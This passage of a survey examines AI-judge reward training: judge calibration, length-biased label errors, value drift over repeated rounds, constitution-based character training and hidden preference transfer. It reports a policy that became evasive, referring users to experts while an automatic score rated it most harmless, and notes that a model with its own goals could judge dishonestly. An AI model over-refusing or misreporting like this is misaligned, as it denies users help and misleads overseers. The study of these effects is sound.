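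The frozen judge's probabilities served as the reward for Qwen3-1.7B, which trained on mathematics problems for 100 steps. Accuracy on a separate test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% for a policy trained on the correct answers and 72.8% for one given random rewards. Throughout the run, the judge's average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy.

Answers grew by about a quarter, from 837 tokens to 1,056, when the judge supplied the reward. They also reached 1,049 tokens when the reward came from the answer key, so the judge's bias toward length wasn't the only cause. Longer answers seem to have been part of learning to solve these problems.

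Several differences could explain why the result was so unlike Zhou's:

- **The policy's accuracy.** It started at 72%, which left much less room for a gap than 20% did.
- **The judge.** It was about 16 times as large as the policy and stayed fixed, whereas Zhou's policy judged itself.
- **The answers.** The policy wrote out its reasoning, which gave the judge more to check.
- **The reward.** It was a probability instead of a yes or no, so the judge could express doubt.

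The experiments don't show which difference mattered most. The judge's special way of producing probabilities wasn't essential, because an ordinary judge built on the same base model and adjusted with the same labels was even more cautious, with an average reward 9 to 13 points below true accuracy.

On harder problems, the judge was no longer cautious and overestimated how many answers were correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained another policy on 1,758 problems that the original model mostly failed, adding credit for partly correct work. The judge gave answers an average 28% probability of being correct, but only 17% were. Its probabilities had been adjusted using easier problems, and that adjustment no longer fitted. Still, the share of wrong answers that it rated as correct stayed at 9–10% throughout training, so the policy didn't learn to exploit it further. Each result comes from a single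 run with one small policy.

### When there is no answer to commit to

Zhou's remedy requires an answer that a program can match exactly, and Zhou leaves open-ended writing to future work. If a judge wrote its own letter first and then rewarded letters that resembled it, the reward would directly favour the judge's own habits, because there are many good ways to write a letter. This would build in the self-preference that other researchers have tried to remove. Two independent solvers who reach the same number are probably right, but two copies of a model may open a letter with the same phrase only because they share a habit.

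The essay experiment already suggests that judges do worse on matters of taste. Scores from GPT-3.5 and the human readers kept rising together for grammar and punctuation, but for depth, detail and style, the readers saw no further improvement, or even a decline, after the first rewrite.

Errors of taste may also do more damage in training than scattered mistakes. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, measured the direction in which a training update would move a model and compared it with the direction under correct labels. A score of 1 means the same direction, and a negative score means a partly opposite one. Their table of label errors for Qwen3-1.7B includes these cases:

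| Labels used as the reward | Share of labels that were wrong | Match with correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Random errors | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Errors that follow answer length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Errors that follow answer length | 31.4% | −0.13 |

Random errors in the reward push the weights in different directions and largely cancel across a large batch. This helps explain why rewarding agreement with the majority answer works well at first, even though some majority answers are wrong. An error that depends on length pushes the weights the same way on every prompt, and a preference for long answers or warm openings can do the same.

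However, a shared preference doesn't always spoil an update. An ordinary reward model with such preferences still scored 0.98. Wilson and colleagues compared single updates, but small differences can add up over a long run. Majority voting matched correct labels almost perfectly at each step they could measure reliably, yet the policy trained on correct labels was more accurate on new problems by the end.

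The limit on the gap between a judge's verdicts and the truth is also less useful for style. If people would accept 95% of a model's answers, a judge can overstate the acceptable share by at most 5 percentage points. But this limit is based on judging each answer separately, so it doesn't account for stock phrases that annoy people only when they are repeated across many answers.

*Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) studied tasks that are less clear-cut than mathematics but less subjective than taste, such as recognizing sentiment, humour and intentions. People had labelled the test examples, but the training rewards didn't use human labels. When a Qwen model was trained on rewards from its own verdicts, its scores rose by 2.0 to 2.5 points on three tests and fell by 2.7 on humour.

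A frozen copy of the model was a better judge when it broke each comparison into smaller questions. To decide whether "Nice job" was praise or sarcasm, for example, it could ask whether the speaker's tone matched the words, then check the clip. Rewards based on these checks raised scores by 3.2 to 6.4 points on three tests and by 30.7 points on a test of following users' preferences. A language model graded that last test, so the largest gain is among the less certain. The approach depends on finding evidence in the material that favours one interpretation, and there may be none when two answers are equally accurate but differ in style.

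## Whether values shift along with style, 2023–2026

A judge that scores answers against a written principle has to interpret the principle. For example, "Do what's best for humanity" doesn't specify whether an assistant should give political opinions. The judge rewards answers that fit its interpretation, and training teaches the policy the same interpretation. If the policy then judges the next round, a peculiar interpretation could get stronger, just as a stock phrase can become more common.

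### The worry

Kundu, Bai and colleagues described one part of this worry in 2023. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, they trained an Anthropic model to do what's best for humanity, and warned that such a broad principle leaves its interpretation to the AI system. They expected that interpretation to vary with culture, language and era, presumably because it depends on the text the model learned from.

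Quintin Pope, who was studying how AI systems might shape their successors, argued that any mild preference in a model could grow if the model filters the next model's training text. This includes factual beliefs and attitudes to religion or politics. For example, suppose a model slightly biased against some group removes passages it considers implausible. It will drop some favourable passages about that group and keep hostile ones. The next model learns from the skewed text, becomes more biased and filters more heavily.

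That example involves filtering text, but a judge has similar influence because it selects which answers the policy learns from. The earlier algebra also applies to values as well as tics. A small, steady bonus for one political stance multiplies its odds each round, just as it would for a favourite word. The stance is harder to notice because it appears only when someone asks about the subject.

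Pope also worried that words could change their meaning. A model trained on human text has to use words roughly as people do, but repeated training on text it selected could make its usage drift from theirs. The word "harmless" could then stay in the constitution while the judge applied a different standard each round. Pope presented these as risks to investigate and had no experiment showing them.

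### The case that the values are already there

A model that judges its own answers gets no new information, so it isn't obvious why training on those judgments should improve its behaviour. In May 2023, the blog Astral Codex Ten compared Constitutional AI to a perpetual motion machine, but suggested it could work because a model's knowledge of ethics doesn't automatically govern its behaviour, and AI feedback connects the two. For example, a model can write a good essay on why racism is wrong and still give racist answers. The post added that this wouldn't work on a model with goals of its own to protect, because it could judge dishonestly.

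Young (2026), in *Why Does RLAIF Work At All?*, makes a similar argument mathematically. In this account, a model learns human values during pretraining but makes little use of them when it writes, and a constitution draws them out. Young assumes that

safety of an answer = ⟨h, v⟩ + noise

Here h is the list of numbers that represents the answer inside the model, v is the direction in which answers become safer, and the brackets measure how far h lies along v. The untrained policy favours answers along another direction, w, because most of the text it learned from has nothing to do with values. A judge with a constitution favours answers along a third direction, c. One full round of DPO then gives

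new direction of the policy = w + c/β

A small amount of this training makes the policy safer if and only if the judge's scores and true safety tend to rise together across the policy's own answers.

Young gives an example with two dimensions and β = 1. Safety is (1, 0), the untrained policy is (0.1, 0.995) and the judge is (0.95, 0.31). On a scale where 1 means pointing directly at safety and 0 means unrelated to it, training raises the policy's score from 0.10 to 0.63. If a bad constitution points the judge towards (−0.8, 0.6), training lowers the score to −0.40. Young warns that such a constitution needn't look malicious, and that instructions to be authentic or to avoid preaching might have this effect.

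The account has some indirect support. Young cites research that found a single internal direction controlling refusals in 13 chat models, and found the same direction in base models before any safety training. So pretraining does teach models to recognize harmful requests. But refusal is a coarse distinction, so this is weak evidence about whether models have also learned subtler values.

Young also derives a limit. When a judge picks the safer of two answers, even the best constitution falls short of a perfect judge by

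shortfall = (1 − ρ)σ/√π

where ρ is the correlation between true safety and the model's internal estimate of it, and σ is how much safety varies between answers. With ρ = 0.9 the shortfall is about 0.06σ, and with ρ = 0.5 it is about 0.28σ. Values that were rare in the pretraining text, such as the norms of a small culture or views on a new dilemma, would have a low ρ. Young concludes that those still require human feedback.

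The paper has no new experiments, and it treats safety as a single direction that everyone would agree on. Young acknowledges that a constitution draws out the values contained in internet text, which may not be the right ones.

### What each account predicts over many rounds

Young considers two possible outcomes of repeated training. If the constitution always activates the same direction in the judge, the policy settles on that direction and becomes safer until it reaches the limit described above. If training changes how the judge interprets the constitution, the direction could drift, possibly towards harm.

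The rows below extend Young's example to compare them. The judge's direction stays fixed in the first row and turns 10 degrees further from safety after each round in the second. Each round starts from the latest policy and uses it as the reference.

| Judge's interpretation | Start | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Turns 10 degrees a round | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

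The second policy improves for three rounds, then declines. Its preference for safety keeps growing in absolute terms until the eighth round, but from the fourth round its other preferences grow faster. Scores on a safety test could therefore keep rising while the model's preference for safety weakened relative to its other preferences.

Even with a fixed judge, the policy approaches the judge's own direction, which scores 0.95, rather than safety itself, so it learns the judge's errors as well as its sound judgments. Pretrained values and entrenchment are therefore compatible, because a judge can draw out mostly good values and also entrench its own misreading of them in the policy. The accounts differ on whether the judge's interpretation stays the same once training begins.

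Earlier experiments give some reason to think that a fixed rubric won't keep a judge's standards steady. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, the rubric's wording stayed the same, but the judge came to score the same answers higher. In the original self-rewarding experiment, though, the judge's agreement with human rankings rose slightly. Both results concern the general quality of answers, not moral or political values.

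Young's reassuring case also leaves out many of the habits that people complain about, because it assumes that more of a value is always better. Assertiveness, formality and detail each have a right amount, and Young shows that in such cases no single direction improves every answer. A judge that always prefers the warmer reply improves a policy that is too cold but makes it worse once it is warm enough.

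### One broad principle

Kundu and colleagues tested how well a very short constitution could guide a judge model. The constitution had one principle, worded nine ways, such as asking which answer is less of a threat to humanity. The judge, a pretrained model with 175 billion parameters, compared two answers to each of 97,706 questions, using a randomly chosen wording each time. The questions probed traits such as a stated desire for power or survival. Kundu and colleagues then trained a preference model on the judge's choices.

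In one test, the judge's interpretation matched people's very well. Kundu and colleagues took 500 pairs of answers where four crowdworkers had agreed which answer was less harmful. The new preference model picked that answer more often than a model trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, although its own questions hadn't targeted ordinary harms. This is the best evidence here for Young's account. For the power and survival traits, the approach worked adequately only at 175 billion parameters, where it did much better than at 52 billion.

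The preference model matched the researchers' intentions less closely on self-identity. They wanted it to mark down answers in which an AI insists on its right to an identity, but it did so only about 60% of the time. They suspected that self-identity was too loosely connected to the good of humanity. A preference model trained with principles written for the specific traits did better, so a vague principle leaves room for the model's judgments to differ from what the researchers intended.

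Kundu and colleagues then trained three policies by reinforcement learning, all starting from an assistant that already had some training on human feedback for helpfulness. The first policy's reward used only the new AI labels. The policy did well for about 250 steps and then became evasive, telling users to consult human experts instead. Crowdworkers found it less and less helpful. The second policy, whose reward also drew on human judgments of helpfulness, avoided this problem. It was nearly as helpful and harmless as the third, which was trained with the original Constitutional AI principles and human helpfulness labels.

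An automatic harmfulness score rated the evasive policy as the most harmless of the three, but crowdworkers, who were told to penalize needless evasion, marked it down. A developer who watched only the automatic score would have seen steady progress. The human helpfulness labels kept the second policy from drifting, which fits Pope's advice to keep a strong connection to human data.

The two new policies also changed in a way not mentioned in any of the nine wordings. Kundu and colleagues showed them statements on politics, religion, ethics and personality and asked whether they would say such things. Both answered "no" to nearly everything. When asked about welcoming immigrants, one policy called it an important human value but declined to give an opinion. It had apparently learned that an AI system that serves humanity shouldn't have opinions of its own.

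This neutrality may be a sensible extension of the principle, since several of its wordings call for answers that put humanity's interests above the AI's, and many users might prefer it. But the crowdworkers compared answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, not for whether the neutrality was desirable. The preference model also stayed fixed during each run, so the experiment couldn't show what would happen if the neutral model were used to judge answers in the next round of training.

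### Principles that models wrote for themselves

Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2025), in *Latent Principle Discovery for Language Model Self-Improvement*, let three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters write their own principles over four rounds. In each round:

1. The model answered a prompt.
2. It saw a reference answer from public data and proposed principles that might bring its own answer closer.
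3. It revised its answer under each principle, without the reference in view.
4. The researchers kept the revision whose wording overlapped most with the reference, if it was an improvement.
5. They fine-tuned the model on the first answer, the principle and the revision together.

This was imitation training, with selection based on fixed references instead of a judge. It still shows which principles the models use when nobody supplies any.

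In one version, Ramji and colleagues grouped similar principles and used one to represent each group. Most of the training examples for IBM's Granite 3.1-8B and Meta's Llama 3.1-8B fell under principles about conciseness and clarity or about empathy. These resemble rules of style and manners more than rules of ethics. Both models learned from the same prompts, so their similarity may not reflect a shared taste. A quarter of the prompts asked for summaries, and another quarter came from conversations about helpfulness and harm. The researchers think the data explains the emphasis.

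Some of the rarer principles involve values. Llama's list of 29 includes "Transparency and Honesty" and a principle of offering a plausible but incomplete answer, or an educated guess, when the model lacks direct information. A guess can be honest if the model labels it as one, but the principle doesn't include that condition, which a human author would probably have added.

By the fourth round, the lists of principles had shrunk to about half their first-round length or less, and the models increasingly reused old principles instead of generating new ones. This looks like the settling that Young describes, but it could equally be the start of entrenchment, because a short, stable list can contain a bad principle. The references probably helped keep the process steady, and a self-rewarding loop doesn't have them.

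The gains had mostly levelled off by then. Without the grouping, Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 26.9% to 35.6% in three rounds and fell to 33.4% in the fourth. Granite's win rate followed the same pattern, while that of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B was still rising slightly, at 40.2%.

In another test, a judge compared each new answer with the original model's answer on whichever principle the new model had chosen. If the model chose directness, the judge picked the more direct answer. Qwen won 68.2% of these comparisons after one round and 73.4% after four. The rise shows that Qwen got better at following its own principles. The reported tests relied on model judges and didn't measure whether people share those principles. Ramji and colleagues recommend that people review the principles in every round.

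### Training a character

Developers also use constitutions to give an assistant a personality. Anthropic does this for Claude with a form of Constitutional AI but hasn't disclosed the full method, as Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues note in *Open Character Training* (2025). They built an open version and used it to train three small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families to take on 11 characters, including loving, sarcastic and malicious ones.

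Each character had a constitution of about ten first-person statements. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered prompts in character, and the small model answered the same prompts normally. The researchers used DPO to train the small model to prefer the larger model's answers. The small model then wrote 10,000 texts about its character and held 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers fine-tuned it on both.

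In this last stage, the model trains on its own interpretation. After Llama was trained to be nonchalant, it wrote an encyclopedia entry that explained its name as "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI" and listed eight guiding principles. The researchers deliberately included such inventions to teach details that the constitution had left out.

Training on self-written text made the characters more durable. Maiya and colleagues put an ordinary assistant's answer into a conversation and asked the trained model to continue. A classifier then checked whether the continuation was in character, with 1 as a perfect score. After DPO alone, Llama scored 0.79, Qwen 0.66 and Gemma 0.84. Adding the training on self-written text raised the scores to 0.95, 0.86 and 0.95. A model can therefore strengthen a character by training on its own elaborations of it, though here it did so in a single pass of imitation,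 without a reward.

To measure values more broadly, the researchers told each model to adopt one of two traits without saying which, then had a judge guess its choice. They repeated this 25,000 times with about 150 traits and ranked the traits for each model. The average correlation between the three models' rankings was 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the loving constitution. The models also avoided opposite traits, such as arrogance, that the constitution hadn't asked them to avoid.

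That could mean all three models had learned much the same idea of a loving character in pretraining, as Young would expect. But GLM 4.5 Air taught all three and judged which traits they had chosen. The models may have converged on its interpretation of those traits, which it would then be likely to recognize as the judge. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge this possible circularity and suggest using human raters and other judges.

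The "flourishing" constitution, which comes from the principle of doing what's best for humanity, describes a candid assistant that tells hard truths. But after training with this constitution, Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to 47.9%. Llama's fell by 3 points, and Gemma's hardly changed.

### A disposition the judge never mentioned

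A judge may also pass on a preference that isn't in any principle. In Kim and Choi's October 2026 experiment, policies gave a judge's favourite animal a slightly higher probability in 17 of 48 combinations, although their actual choices hardly changed.

The reward was the log-likelihood that the judge gave each list. With invented words, the judge favoured lists that shared letters with the animal's name. With numbers, it slightly favoured larger or smaller values, depending on the animal. The trait persisted when the researchers replaced the scores with ranks, so the ranking of the answers was enough to transmit it.

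Calling this a transfer of values may overstate it, because much of the signal came from the animal's name simply appearing in the instructions. When Kim and Choi told the judge to hate the animal, its numbers still mostly leaned the same way. They also trained policies in six combinations under each of three versions of the instructions. The trait transferred in five of the six when the instructions said the judge loved the animal, in three when they said it hated the animal, and in two when they said only that it had read about the animal.

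Kim and Choi then used traits that a developer might reasonably worry about. They told one judge that it loved being harsh and valued harshness, and the other that it loved being gentle and valued gentleness. The other two pairs of traits were rude and polite, and persuasive and neutral. The policies still wrote only invented words or numbers. Two models, two kinds of list and three pairs of traits made 12 combinations, each with 40 pairs of runs.

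At several points during training, the researchers asked the policies about their own manner and calculated how likely they were to give each possible answer. From these likelihoods, they worked out which answer each policy would choose. The choices shifted clearly in five combinations:

| Policy and type of list | Judge's trait | Shift towards the judge's trait |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, invented words | Rude | 0.75 to 1.00 points |
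| Qwen, invented words | Harsh | 0.31 to 0.66 points |
| Qwen, numbers | Rude | 0.47 to 0.66 points |
| Qwen, numbers | Persuasive | −0.62 to −0.81 points |
| Llama, numbers | Harsh | −0.75 points |

The shifts are measured in percentage points at the stages of training where the change was statistically clear. None exceeded one point, and two went in the wrong direction. The most consistent change in the underlying preference came from the harsh judge with Qwen's invented words, averaging 0.95 times the spread between pairs of runs at the end of training. This effect was reliable but changed the model's choices very little. The figures measure the likelihood of fixed answers, so they don't show that the model became ruder in conversation.

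During training, the underlying preferences of two of the Qwen policies that wrote numbers first moved towards the judge's trait and then away from it, although the judge never changed. Kim and Choi explain that the same scores can push a policy in a different direction as the policy changes. This complicates Young's prediction of steady movement under a fixed judge, at least in runs of this kind.

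Developers could still use Kim and Choi's measurements to screen a judge for a list of known traits before training. By comparing the judge's scores with the starting policy's likely response to them, they identified the three combinations that showed no transfer and the initial direction of the other nine. A judge from another family, which produced no clear shift in the animal tests, might also help, but they didn't try that with rudeness or harshness.

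### Following values from round to round

None of these experiments both tracked a model's values over several rounds of AI rewards and had people check the changes. Kundu and colleagues used human raters but ran only one round, while Ramji and colleagues ran four without them. In preference tests by Roe and colleagues, planted misalignment hardly grew, but the labels always favoured the newest model and a language model measured the misalignment.

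Pope outlined a method that could detect shifts in values. Researchers would collect answers from a model before and after training, group them by meaning, and see which groups came mostly from the newer model. If 90% of the positive statements about geese came from the newer model, training had probably made the model favor geese more. Researchers wouldn't have to guess in advance which value would change.

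Pope planned to have another language model label the groups and flag surprising changes. If that model were closely related to the policy, it might not flag a leaning they share, so people would need to read at least a sample. They would also need to repeat the comparison against the original model after every round. In the worked example with the drifting judge, a test that stopped after three rounds would have shown only improvement.
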